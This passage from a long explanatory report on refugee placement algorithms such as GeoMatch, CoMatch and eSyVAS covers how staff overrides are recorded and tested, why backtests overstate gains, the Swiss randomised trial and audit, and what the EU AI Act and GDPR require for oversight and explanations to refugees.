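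The next exercise could use real proposals with planted errors. One family's record might list fluent English for a couple who speak none, and one office might have lost its Tigrinya interpreter. Several proposals should look odd but be right, as B does for case 1. Otherwise, trainees would learn only that the software makes mistakes. They would also have to choose a remedy for each problem they spot.

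The people who approve overrides need the same training. A supervisor will approve moves to popular offices too readily if they think the employment score is the only reason for a proposal, and a decision-maker who thinks the program has already considered illness will dismiss an interviewer's warning.

### Leaving some of the matches to people

In all these arrangements, staff judge proposals that the software has already made. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, from August 2025, instead describes a program, CoMatch, that makes only some of the matches and leaves the others entirely to a person, who never has to decide whether to trust a suggestion.

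Suppose there are $n$ cases and the agency wants people to place $b$ of them. CoMatch solves the usual matching problem with one extra condition:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{\ell} u_{i\ell}\,x_{i\ell} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{\ell} x_{i\ell} = n-b$$

The program picks the $n-b$ matches with the highest total score, and a person fills the remaining places with the remaining cases.

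The best value of $b$ depends on how good the people and the software are, so CoMatch learns it by trial. For each value it keeps the average result so far, $\bar{r}_b$, and the number of times it has tried that value, $m_b$. In each round it uses the value with the highest

$$\bar{r}_b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{m_b}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds planned. The second term is large for values that the program has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle on one too early. Leaving everything to people and leaving everything to the software are both among the options. With the best $b$, the average result therefore can't be worse than that of either alone.

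To test this, the researchers recruited 800 people online and had them assign patients to appointments in a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with room for two patients each. The software matched up to 15 patients first, and the participant had two minutes to place the rest. A grid showed in shades of green how likely each patient was to attend each appointment, and a running score showed how good the arrangement was. Each participant did eight tasks, for a total of 6,400. The researchers then used these decisions to simulate the learning process.

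Results were best when people placed 18 of the 20 patients and the software placed two. This did better than leaving all 20 to either. Skill made a difference, but not a simple one:

| Participants, ranked by their own results | Number | Best number of patients to leave to them |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 320 | 20 |
| Middle 20% | 160 | 15 |
| Bottom 40% | 320 | 18 |

The best participants did not need the software. The best number for the weakest was 18, although one would expect them to need the software most. The researchers explain that this group did poorly whenever it had more than ten patients to place and that the software alone did slightly worse, so no division of the work was reliably better than the others. A manager therefore can't conclude that less skilled staff should be given fewer decisions.

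The experiment was also designed to favour the human participants, who saw accurate chances of attendance while the software had to work with inaccurate ones. A computer given the accurate figures could have found the best arrangement in a moment, but participants spent their two minutes on the arithmetic, which people do slowly. Caseworkers have no such table of more accurate employment scores, so it makes more sense for them to supply missing facts and let the program do the matching.

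The time limit may explain part of the result. In a pilot with 90 seconds per task, many people didn't finish, and in the main study the researchers filled any gaps in people's answers at random. Taking two patients off the list helps someone who is running out of time, even if the software places those two no better than a person would. A caseworker with a whole morning might gain nothing from having fewer people to place.

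CoMatch's way of choosing which matches to make would also cause trouble in refugee placement. In the three-case example, suppose the software makes one match and leaves two to a caseworker. CoMatch sends case 1 to A because that match has the highest single score, 0.60. However the caseworker places the other two, the total can't exceed 1.15, while the best matching reaches 1.35. The earlier calculation showed that this placement would be a poor override, and here the software makes it before anyone can look at the case.

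An agency could avoid this by having the program work out the full matching first and fix only the placements that would lower the total most if changed. Moving case 2 out of A would lower the total by at least 0.20, while moving case 1 out of B or case 3 out of C would lower it by at least 0.15. The program would therefore place case 2 in A, and the caseworker would decide which of the other two goes to B and which to C. The total would be 1.35 or 1.20, depending on the caseworker's choice, compared with 1.15 under CoMatch. Staff would still need to check case 2's file for a medical need or a relative before the program fixed that placement.

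Learning the best division by trial would be harder still. Each simulated run used 2,000 tasks. An agency that matches once a week would need more than 38 years to do as many, and it would wait at least 90 days for the result of each placement. Comparing two or three divisions instead of sixteen would take far fewer rounds, but the agency would still be trying out the worse ones on real families. The researchers conclude that future systems should choose *which* decisions to leave to people, not only how many. In placement, the natural candidates are the families whose files contain something the model can't read.

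## Recording overrides and testing whether they help

An agency can learn which files those are only by recording what staff changed and why. It needs the same records to find out whether the changes helped.

### What to write down

The record below covers an override for case 1, whose caseworker has heard of a job in A. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts given to the model | Two adults, some English, experience in food processing. No corrections. |
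| Locations shown | B as the proposal, A and C as alternatives |
| Scores shown | A 0.60, B 0.50, C 0.30 |
| Version and settings | Employment model 4, forecast of 900 arrivals, one place left in A |
| Override cost shown | 0.20 |
| Kind of reason | Missing information about work |
| Reason in words | A bakery in A has offered the first adult a job from 1 May. Confirmed by phone on 12 March. |
| Final placement | A, on 12 March. Any later change goes on a new line. |
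| Other families moved | Case 2, from A to B |
| Outcome after 90 days | First adult works at the bakery, second adult has no job, family still lives in A |

The program can fill in most of this record automatically, so the caseworker mainly has to add the reason. It should save the same record, without a reason, whenever staff accept a proposal, so that the agency can compare overrides with accepted proposals.

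The program's version and settings are easy to leave out of an override record. If the agency lowers its forecast in July, the program may stop making the kind of proposal that staff rejected in June. The June overrides would then not be evidence against the current program.

The line about other families is even easier to forget. Judged by case 1 alone, the override succeeded, because the first adult has a job. But case 2's score fell by 0.30, and the agency will see the result only if it follows up case 2 as well. When the loss falls on families who haven't arrived yet, the agency has nobody to follow up, and the override cost is the only record of the loss.

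What counts as a good result depends on the caseworker's reason for the override. Suppose the caseworker had moved case 1 to A so that the family could be near a sister, and neither adult had a job after 90 days. That wouldn't mean the override had failed, because its purpose wasn't employment. A better test would be whether the family stayed and whether the sister helped them.

### Why overridden cases are a poor comparison

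Comparing employment after overrides with employment after accepted proposals can easily give the wrong answer about whether overrides help, because staff override unusual cases.

Suppose an agency places 1,000 people, 100 of whom are seriously ill. Staff override the proposals for those 100 to put them near a good hospital, which raises their chance of finding work from 10% to 15%. Staff accept the proposals for the other 900, of whom 35% find work. Comparing the 15% with the 35% makes the overrides look harmful, although they raised employment among the people they affected.

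Overrides can also look more helpful than they are. People who already have a job offer will do well after an override, but many would have found work anywhere. Comparing people with similar records, a common statistical remedy, helps little here because a good override usually depends on something the program's data don't contain.

For a sound test, the agency could randomly assign each new case to one of two equal groups and show staff the algorithm's proposal for only one group. It would later compare outcomes for everyone in one group with those for everyone in the other. Cases in which staff overrode the proposal must stay in their assigned group, since removing them would take unusual families out of one group but not the other.

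Families compete for the same places, which complicates the trial. If the program gives location A's last place to a family in the first half, a family in the second half can't have it, so part of the apparent benefit is a loss to the comparison group. Reserving a share of every location's capacity for each half would prevent this.

Such a trial shows whether proposals help when staff are free to reject them, but not whether the rejections help. To test that, the agency would have to decide at random which overrides go ahead. This would be unacceptable when the reason for an override is a violent relative or a need for dialysis, but it may be defensible when the caseworker's only reason is a different estimate of job prospects and neither estimate is clearly right.

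### Gains on paper

Most published figures for the benefits of placement software come from backtests. Researchers run the software on refugees who have already been placed, then compare predicted employment under the software's placements with actual employment under the real ones.

According to Immigration Policy Lab (2019), the developers of GeoMatch ran an American backtest in which they trained the model on more than 30,000 refugees whom one agency had placed between 2011 and 2016, then used it to place the people who had arrived at the end of 2016. The median refugee's chance of finding work more than doubled. In the Swiss backtest, the employment rate rose from 15% to 26%, a gain of 73%. Migration Data Portal's *GeoMatch* gives the average gain across the two countries as roughly 40–70%. In Trapp and colleagues' backtest of Annie, the gain was 22% to 38%.

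These figures shaped expectations long before anyone had results from real placements. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023, updated March 2024) quotes the Swiss justice minister, Beat Jans, as saying that ETH Zurich predicted a significant rise in employment and lower welfare costs.

Lee and colleagues object that such backtests use the model's predictions twice, first to choose the placements and then to grade them. This would be fair if the predictions were right for everyone in every location, but a model that is accurate about the people staff used to send to an office may be wrong about the people the software would send there.

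Chance errors in the model's estimates also inflate the backtest result. In an earlier example, a refugee had a true chance of 0.30 in every location, and the program picked the one where the model estimated 0.37. A backtest would count that as a gain of 23%, although the choice of location made no difference. This is an extreme case, since real locations do differ and the program can't always choose the highest score. Still, the false gain is about as large as the lower end of Annie's range. Refitting the model on resampled records, as Trapp and colleagues did, doesn't expose the problem, because every resample comes from the same people.

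A fairer backtest would grade the placements with a second model, fitted to data on different people. This would remove the benefit of chance errors in the first model, but not of errors that both models share, such as attributing factory workers' success to an office because staff tended to send them there.

Researchers could avoid predictions by looking only at people whom staff happened to send where the software would have sent them, but few people qualify. If HIAS had spread its 329 cases from 2017 evenly and at random over 20 offices, only about 16 would have gone where the software would have sent them.

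### Counterfactual harm

Lee and colleagues call an algorithm counterfactually harmful to a group of refugees if fewer of them would have found work under it than under the old way of placing them. Nobody can observe this directly, but a matching is certainly harmless if it leaves everyone who found a job where they were, because moving the others can raise the number employed but not lower it.

The researchers therefore look for the smallest change in the employment scores that makes the program choose such a matching. Suppose the three cases are single people, and staff had sent case 1 to A, where it found work. The method keeps case 1 there and matches the others as well as possible, for example case 2 to B and case 3 to C. It then raises the score of each of these matches to the case's best adjusted score plus the price of the place:

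| Match | Old score | Best adjusted score | Price of the place | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 to A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Case 2 to B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Case 3 to C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The new scores add up to 1.35, the same as the original best matching, and a tiny extra amount breaks the tie. The scores have risen by a total of 0.20, which is also how much forcing case 1 into A lowers the original total.

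This works only in hindsight, because nobody knows which of next week's arrivals will find work. So the researchers trained a neural network on earlier groups to predict the changes for new groups.

They couldn't get real refugee data, so they invented 5,000 groups of 100 refugees, using public statistics, and placed them in ten US states. Since they had also invented the outcomes, they knew how each person would have done everywhere. They made the model wrong on purpose, with chances 60% too high in half the states and 60% too low in the rest. To imitate staff of different ability, they started from the ideal placements and shuffled some of them. The table gives the share of 500 test groups that each version of the algorithm harmed:

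| Share of ideal placements shuffled | Flawed model | Flawed model with correction | True chances known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% | 0% |
| A quarter | 55% | 45% | 24% |
| Half | 41% | 34% | 14% |
| Three quarters | 25% | 23% | 9% |
| All | 16% | 16% | 6% |

The flawed model harmed most of the groups when the imitation staff were very good, and about one in six when they placed people at random. Some of that harm is bad luck, since even an algorithm that knew everyone's true chances left 6% of groups worse off than random placement did.

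It matters a great deal which row resembles real staff. In the LIRS simulation, staff's placements scored barely better than random ones, which suggests that real staff resemble the last row, where the correction made no difference. But that simulation also used a model's predictions to score placements, so the same objection applies to it.

The 60% errors are an assumption too. The experiment shows that an algorithm can look good in a backtest and still do harm, but not that GeoMatch or Annie has done so. In the experiment, the algorithm also replaces staff, who in practice might override some of its worst proposals. Lee and colleagues identify that as a question for later work.

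### The Swiss trial

A trial that measures real outcomes is the best answer to the objection. According to Stanford University, GeoMatch's developers wanted the Swiss programme to include a rigorous evaluation, and it began as a large randomised trial in 2020.

Bansak and colleagues found that GeoMatch's proposals raised the share of cases with someone in work after 36 months to about 52.9%, from 47.7% under random assignment to cantons. That is a relative gain of 11%, compared with 73% in the Swiss backtest. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the people, years and measures of employment differ, but the gap is too large to justify using the backtest to forecast what an agency will gain.

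The trial is good evidence that the proposals helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With about 1,000 cases in each half, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so the true gain at 36 months could be from about 1 to 10 points.

It offers almost no evidence about overrides. Officers followed about 97% of the proposals and rejected only about 35 of GeoMatch's. Even if each of those overrides had raised the family's chance of employment by 20 percentage points, the average for GeoMatch's half would have risen by 0.7 points, far too little to detect.

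The comparison with random cantons makes sense in Switzerland, where officials had mainly tried to spread people evenly. It is less informative for an agency whose staff choose locations themselves, where the useful comparison is with what staff would do without the tool.

### What the Dutch and American agencies have reported

The Dutch pilot also seems to include a randomised trial. *Woo-verzoek GeoMatch*, a freedom-of-information request that the journalist Evaline Schot sent to COA in April 2025, describes the pilot as based on a randomised study with a control group. Schot asked what share of people were in the treatment group, when COA would stop the trial, what it would count as success, and how often staff accepted the proposals. She also asked for the developers' pre-pilot study of GeoMatch's likely impact.

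As of late 2026, COA doesn't appear to have published any results or the acceptance rate. Utrecht University quotes a researcher as saying that "everyone loses" under the Dutch system, but without results there is no more evidence for that claim than for the benefits COA hopes for.

COA would also need to define an acceptance rate. If the decision-maker picks GeoMatch's third suggestion over a region that the interviewer added, COA could count that as following the tool, although GeoMatch ranked two other regions higher.

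According to Global Compact on Refugees, staff at Global Refuge in the United States said GeoMatch had improved their workflow, but data on refugees' outcomes were still being collected. Neither the agency nor the developers seem to have published those outcomes since.

### How many cases a trial needs

COA's target, a rise in first-year employment from about 12% to 16%, can serve as an example. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is approximately

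$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the employment rates without and with the tool. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% if the tool has no effect, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. If $p_1$ is 0.12 and $p_2$ is 0.16, the trial needs about 1,180 cases per group.

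That assumes staff use the tool fully. If they ignore it half the time and do what they would have done anyway, the gain shrinks to two percentage points. Detecting the difference between 12% and 14% then takes about 4,430 cases per group. Halving the effect nearly quadruples the number of cases needed because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference.

With more than 35,000 placements a year, COA could probably find enough cases for either trial within a year. It would then have to wait another year after the last family moved in. HIAS would have struggled to find enough cases. A 22% increase in employment, the bottom of Annie's range, would have raised the employment rate from 32% to 39%. Detecting that increase takes about 730 cases per group, more than four years of arrivals at the 2017 rate.

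Testing whether overrides help is much harder than recording them. Suppose staff override 3% of proposals, and each override raises the chance of employment by ten percentage points. If an agency allowed overrides in half of its cases and forbade them in the other half, the employment rates would differ by only 0.3 percentage points, and detecting that difference would take about 186,000 cases in each half.

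Randomizing only the disputed cases is far more efficient. To detect a difference between 12% and 22%, an agency needs about 440 such cases, split evenly between two groups. At an override rate of 3%, it would have to go through nearly 15,000 proposals to find that many. It would actually need more proposals, because many overrides have medical or family reasons and can't be left to chance.

A smaller agency can still test the information it shows staff. It could randomly show the estimated loss from an override on some cards and leave it off others, then plant a few known errors in practice files and count how many errors staff catch. This test gives results in weeks, but it measures whether staff judge proposals better, not whether families end up better off.

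### What an audit found when staff overrode most proposals

Switzerland also has the most detailed public account of how staff override placement software, but it concerns a different program, the government's eSyVAS. This electronic system distributes asylum seekers across the 26 cantons in proportion to population, both overall and within certain groups, such as unaccompanied minors and people with medical needs. It does not forecast whether they will find jobs.

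*Répartition des personnes requérantes d'asile entre les cantons* (2024), a report by the Swiss parliament's evaluation service (Contrôle parlementaire de l'administration), examines how asylum seekers are distributed among the cantons. Its data analysis comes from an expert report the service commissioned, *Analyse des Algorithmus und seiner Nutzung zur Verteilung der Asylsuchenden* (Herrmann, Zogg and Lutz, 2024).

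Staff in the federal asylum centres can override a proposal, and a central office can correct the placement afterwards. That office can also change how much each criterion counts or, at a canton's request, pause new placements there. Staff overrode the proposal in 57% of the 72,562 placements between March 2019 and June 2023, although training material describes an override as always an exception. The central office corrected 6% of placements, and 62% were overridden, corrected or both. These figures exclude people with the special protection status for Ukrainians.

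Most of these overrides probably didn't reflect disagreement with the algorithm. About 26% sent a newborn to the mother's canton, and 22% placed someone near close relatives. The law requires officials to consider relatives, but the algorithm doesn't account for them, so staff must do so by hand. Herrmann and colleagues found that more than half of the corrections they sampled came from the GeoMatch pilot. When officers followed GeoMatch, the older system recorded a departure from its own proposal.

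The GeoMatch trial left out most families who had to go to a particular canton, while eSyVAS made a proposal for everyone. GeoMatch's 3% override rate is therefore not good evidence that Swiss officials trust it far more than eSyVAS. An override record should have a separate category for cases in which staff had no choice.

Override rates also varied by region, from 27% of proposals in the Zurich region to 62% in western Switzerland. Only some centres required a supervisor's permission to override. The central office spent only a few seconds checking each placement. Differences between cases may explain some of the variation, but the Contrôle parlementaire de l’administration warns that it may also reflect unequal treatment.

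The records had several weaknesses that an agency could avoid:

- *Reasons that nobody else can understand.* Staff had entered a reason for every override, but 28.5% fell under "other", with an explanation in free text. Herrmann and colleagues couldn't follow about a third of the explanations they sampled, such as "see e-mail" or "code 812". The parliamentary evaluation puts the number of unclear reasons at 415, but that is the count in a 10% sample. The full number is probably about 4,000.
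- *Settings missing from the documentation.* If the algorithm ranked a canton in the asylum seeker's current region among its top three, staff saw that canton as the proposal, even if another ranked first. The rule had once covered the top five. The documents that the experts received mentioned neither this nor the double weight for minors and medical cases. The justice department replied that the settings are stored in the application itself.
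- *Lost history.* When someone later moved to another canton, the new placement replaced the old one in the data, so the experts couldn't reconstruct the original decision.

Because of these gaps, the net effect of the overrides is unknown. Contrôle parlementaire de l’administration concludes that they made the distribution less even by reducing the algorithm's influence. That is plausible, but cantons that received more people through overrides weren't further from their targets overall, and Herrmann and colleagues studied where people ended up without comparing it with where eSyVAS had proposed to send them.

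According to the evaluation, building the compulsory placements into the algorithm probably wouldn't make the distribution more even, since those people have to go to a particular canton anyway. It would still make the records more useful, because the remaining overrides would mostly be judgments worth studying. In September 2023 the migration authority took a smaller step in that direction when it revised its list of reasons to add categories such as resettlement and detention.

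### What should go back into the program

The designers of eSyVAS planned a component that would add up small deviations over the year and gradually correct them. The authority never put it into use. It expected the benefit to be small, and according to the documentation, another reason was that nobody had decided how corrections by central staff should update the running total. Any placement program has to deal with that question.

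| What the record contains | What the agency should do with it |
|---|---|
| The final placement | Update the places left immediately |
| A corrected fact | Change the family's record and match again |
| The same missing fact in many overrides | Consider a new field or compatibility rule |
| Whether the person found work | Add it to the training data, whoever chose the location |
| The fact that staff overrode the proposal | Review it, but don't treat it as proof that the proposal was wrong |

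The last line rules out training the program on past overrides to avoid proposals that staff dislike. Such training would lower the override rate, but the program would be learning to imitate staff, including their habits and prejudices. If caseworkers tend to keep large families out of one town, the program would start doing the same, and the pattern would no longer appear in the override records. The training would also confuse different goals, since an override that places a family near a sister is no evidence that the family's job prospects were poor in the proposed location.

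Lee and colleagues' correction avoids part of this problem because it learns from placements that led to a job, whether or not staff felt strongly about them. Luck still affects the correction, since someone who found work in A might also have found work in B.

Adding the outcomes of overrides to the training data can bias the model's scores. If case 1 goes to A because a bakery has offered a job, the data will record only that a couple with some English did well there, and the model may raise A's score for similar couples who have no such offer. Leaving out every overridden case can also bias the scores. If staff move sick people away from B, the people who remain there are healthier than average, and B will look better than it is. It is safer to keep the overridden cases, add the missing fact to the data where possible, and check how much the scores change when those cases are left out.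 At an override rate of 3% the scores will hardly change, but at 62% they might change a lot.

When staff accept nearly all of the model's proposals, the new records contain few people in places where the model predicted they would do badly. If it underestimates how well Eritreans would do in some region, staff will send hardly any there, and the new records won't contain enough cases to correct the mistake. The random half of the Swiss trial also helps with this problem, because it sent about 1,000 cases to cantons that the model hadn't recommended.

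An agency can keep collecting such evidence after a trial ends. When two locations' adjusted scores differ by less than, say, 0.02, and the caseworker has no objection to either, the program could choose between them at random and record that it did. The expected loss is tiny, and over the years the agency would learn how similar families do in each place.

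## What the law requires and what the family is told

The explanation card is for staff, but the family may want an explanation too, and in Europe it sometimes has a legal right to one. Two EU laws matter most. The AI Act of 2024 puts its main requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers nearly any organisation's use of personal data.

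### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official list of what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The second column applies each item to placement:

| The person overseeing the system can | In refugee placement |
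|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits, and notice faults | Knows that the model has no data on disability |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Opens the file before accepting a proposal |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knows whether a figure is the family's chance of work or a mixture of several things |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Sends the family somewhere else |
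| Interrupt or stop it | Places cases by hand until someone has fixed a fault |

COA and the developer of the Dutch tool agreed not to show staff the charts of important variables. Article 14's requirement on interpretation would probably allow that, because the charts don't explain why the program prefers one region to another. But staff would at least have to know that the employment impact score is not simply the family's chance of finding work.

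The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation that uses the system its own duties. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that gives a caseworker two hours for 30 cases could hardly claim to provide that support. The Dutch arrangement is harder to judge because the decision-maker has the authority while the interviewer knows the family, and Article 26 does not require one person to have both.

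The organisation must also tell people that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. A public authority may not use such a system unless the system is in the EU's database. The organisation must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for testing overrides, because COA's measure of success covers the year after a refugee moves into housing. Under Article 26, the period must suit the system's purpose, so COA would have a good argument for keeping the logs longer.

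Article 86 is the one that benefits the family. As reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the decision, as long as they based it on the system's output.

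### Is placement software high-risk?

These three articles apply only to high-risk systems, and placement software may not be one. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives four for that field: using lie detectors and similar tools, assessing the risk a person poses, helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and detecting or identifying people. GeoMatch does none of these, because it proposes where someone should live and has no part in deciding whether they may stay.

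A better argument for high-risk status comes from the entry on essential public benefits and services. One of the European Commission's examples is software that ranks applicants for specific social housing units by facts such as income, household size and age. The Commission treats it as high-risk because it directly affects access to essential housing. Placement software also divides scarce places among people who need somewhere to live. But the entry is about eligibility, and placement software influences where a refugee gets housing, not whether they get it.

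In another of the Commission's examples, however, software that matches people with the public support services that best fit their needs is not high-risk. GeoMatch seems similar, but the example assumes anonymised data, while GeoMatch makes proposals for identifiable people.

Placement software probably falls outside the list, but this is not yet certain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

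If the use did turn out to be on the list, COA couldn't avoid the classification by having a person make the decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, and that a system can be high-risk even with human involvement. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, and predicting someone's employment from their age, sex and origin is profiling. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Match'In, with its 64 rules, may be such software.

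The duties also won't apply for some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act and moved the deadline for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so COA might have longer still.

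The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a section on remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. Even if that date is correct, the right depends on the system being high-risk, so it is of little use to a refugee until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

### When accepting a proposal is not a human decision

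The GDPR applies now, whatever a system's risk class. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The choice of region where a refugee is placed surely has a significant enough effect. But the decision may not count as "solely" automated, because in all these systems a member of staff takes the last step.

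In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered how much such a step counts, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If it weren't, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender couldn't explain the calculation.

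If a caseworker accepts 97 of every 100 proposals, that rate alone doesn't show whether they are careful or whether they are making the decisions. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the test is whether the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. A caseworker who reads every file, looks for medical needs and relatives, and finds a reason to object in three cases is making decisions. Clicking through the list doesn't count as deciding, even if a manager has told the caseworker to reject one proposal in ten for the sake of the statistics.

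In the Swiss trial, officers rejected random cantons about as rarely as optimised ones, so nearly everyone was assigned the canton shown on the screen. The GDPR doesn't govern Swiss authorities, but a lawyer in an EU country could use similar figures to argue that the software had made the decision. The authority could reply that officers checked for family ties and illness, and had no grounds for preferring one canton to another in other cases. It is uncertain which side a court would take, because SCHUFA concerned a score passed from one company to another and the judges didn't specify what counts as "strongly".

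COA's position depends on figures it hasn't published. If the decision-maker nearly always takes GeoMatch's first region, a court could treat the ranking as the decision. If they often choose a region the interviewer added, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. The acceptance rate that the journalist Evaline Schot requested therefore matters legally too. If Article 22 did apply, COA would probably need a specific law to authorise the practice, because the general Dutch exception for public tasks doesn't cover decisions based on profiling.

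### What a meaningful explanation contains

Article 15 of the GDPR lets someone subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step in the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

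That is a counterfactual explanation, and for case 1 it could be true without telling the family why the program proposed B. Without the couple's English, their score in A would fall from 0.60 to 0.49, and the program would still propose B. So the agency could truthfully tell them that their English made no difference. But the proposal would have changed if there had been a second place in A or no case 2, and neither fact is in the family's own data. A meaningful explanation of a placement has to mention the competition for places. The Court's general standard, the procedure and principles actually applied, seems broad enough to require this.

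An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data also can't simply refuse to give one. It has to submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A refugee could therefore obtain more information than the researchers who used freedom-of-information law and never received GeoMatch's final list of variables. The refugee would send the request to COA, which Alajak and colleagues identify as the data controller, the body legally responsible for how the data are used. The Immigration Policy Lab processes the data on COA's behalf.

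A refugee's claim under the GDPR to learn how the program works gets weaker as staff consider each case more seriously, because the decision is then no longer automated. The refugee can still ask for a copy of their personal data, which probably includes the scores. Article 86 of the AI Act was meant to help in this situation, but a contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR right.

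### The Swiss rulings

Swiss judges have examined the reasons for individual placements more closely than the EU rulings do, though in cases that did not involve employment forecasts. In one case, a man told the migration authority at his hearing that his parents and brother already lived in Switzerland and that being near them would help him psychologically. A week later the authority assigned him to a canton, stating only that it had found no specific interests in favour of any particular one. It did not explain why his relatives didn't count until its letter of 2 April 2025, after the appeal deadline had passed.

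The Federal Administrative Court annulled that assignment on 27 June 2025. According to *F-1855/2025* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2026), the authority had breached his right to be heard, which includes the right to reasons. When someone asks for a canton, or the file contains a circumstance in favour of one, officials must address that request or circumstance specifically in the decision. A standard form isn't enough, and the later letter didn't repair the breach.

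An earlier ruling, of 13 March 2025, concerned a Turkish refugee who had found a therapist he could speak to in his native language. He asked to live in the therapist's canton, but the authority granted him asylum and assigned him to a different one. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *F-1534/2025* (2025) annulled the assignment because, in the court's view, recognised refugees then had a right to choose their canton, and the authority had ignored his.

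The court has since abandoned that view. On 2 July 2026, in *F-1683/2025, F-1684/2025*, five judges of the Bundesverwaltungsgericht rejected an appeal by two Afghan sisters who had been assigned to Aargau and wanted to live near their brother in Zurich. They held that the Refugee Convention doesn't entitle recognised refugees to a free choice of canton and that Switzerland may distribute them in proportion to population. A refugee can now challenge an assignment only on the ground that it breaches family unity. Family normally means spouses and their minor children. Adult relatives count only if one depends on care that the other has to provide, and the sisters hadn't shown such dependence.

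Complaints about missing reasons must also relate to family unity. The man with parents and a brother in Switzerland could probably still have his assignment annulled for lack of reasons, even if a new, properly explained decision then rejected his request. The man with the therapist would probably not have his complaint considered. For medical and personal reasons like his, the officer who reads the file is now the main safeguard.

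None of the three judgments mentions an algorithm. The older distribution program, eSyVAS, may well have proposed the cantons, but the judges examined only what the authority had written. The duty to give reasons still matters for placement software, because an officer can accept a proposal with one click and without recording any reasons. If the family has asked to live near a relative, the officer needs to write down why the authority refused the request, even when accepting the program's proposal.

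Refugees who have asylum can apply to change cantons after they are placed. But holders of an ordinary residence permit are entitled to move only if they aren't unemployed, so people who are out of work because of a poor placement will find it hardest to move.

### The United States

Neither EU law applies to American placements, and no federal statute gives refugees a right to an explanation of their placement. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use "high-impact" AI, but the organisations that used Annie and GeoMatch were private non-profits.

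The Refugee Act of 1980 requires the government to consider job opportunities, affordable housing and the likelihood of self-sufficiency when planning placements, which suits software that predicts employment. It also requires assistance and services to be provided without regard to race, religion, nationality, sex or political opinion. The models used sex and region or country of origin to help choose a location, and no court appears to have decided whether that is compatible with the statute.

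### What COA tells refugees

Alajak and colleagues quote a short notice about GeoMatch on COA's website. It tells refugees that COA combines their data with national data from Statistics Netherlands, and that the computer system uses this to work out an estimate of "how likely it is that you will find work in different regions". The researchers object that the notice contains little about how COA uses the data and reaches a decision, or whether refugees can opt out. They also found no clear guidance in COA's work instructions on explaining the system to refugees. They conclude that refugees can't give meaningful consent.

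To use GeoMatch, COA would probably rely on its legal task, as public bodies normally do, rather than on refugees' consent. Someone who depends on COA for housing isn't free to refuse, so their consent would hardly be valid under the GDPR. Refugees therefore don't have to agree to the use of GeoMatch, but they have a right to object for reasons connected with their own situation. COA must draw their attention to this right clearly and separately from other information, and they should know how to use it.

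A more misleading gap in the notice as quoted is that it describes only the forecast, the first stage of the calculation, and leaves out the matching. A refugee who reads that COA estimates their chances in each region, and is then placed in one of them, will naturally assume that their chances are best there, which is false for a family like case 1.

The Dutch suggestions arrive after the interview, so the refugee has no chance to react to them. A ten-minute call before the decision-maker chooses would let the refugee mention a violent relative in one of the three regions, or a cousin with a spare room in another.

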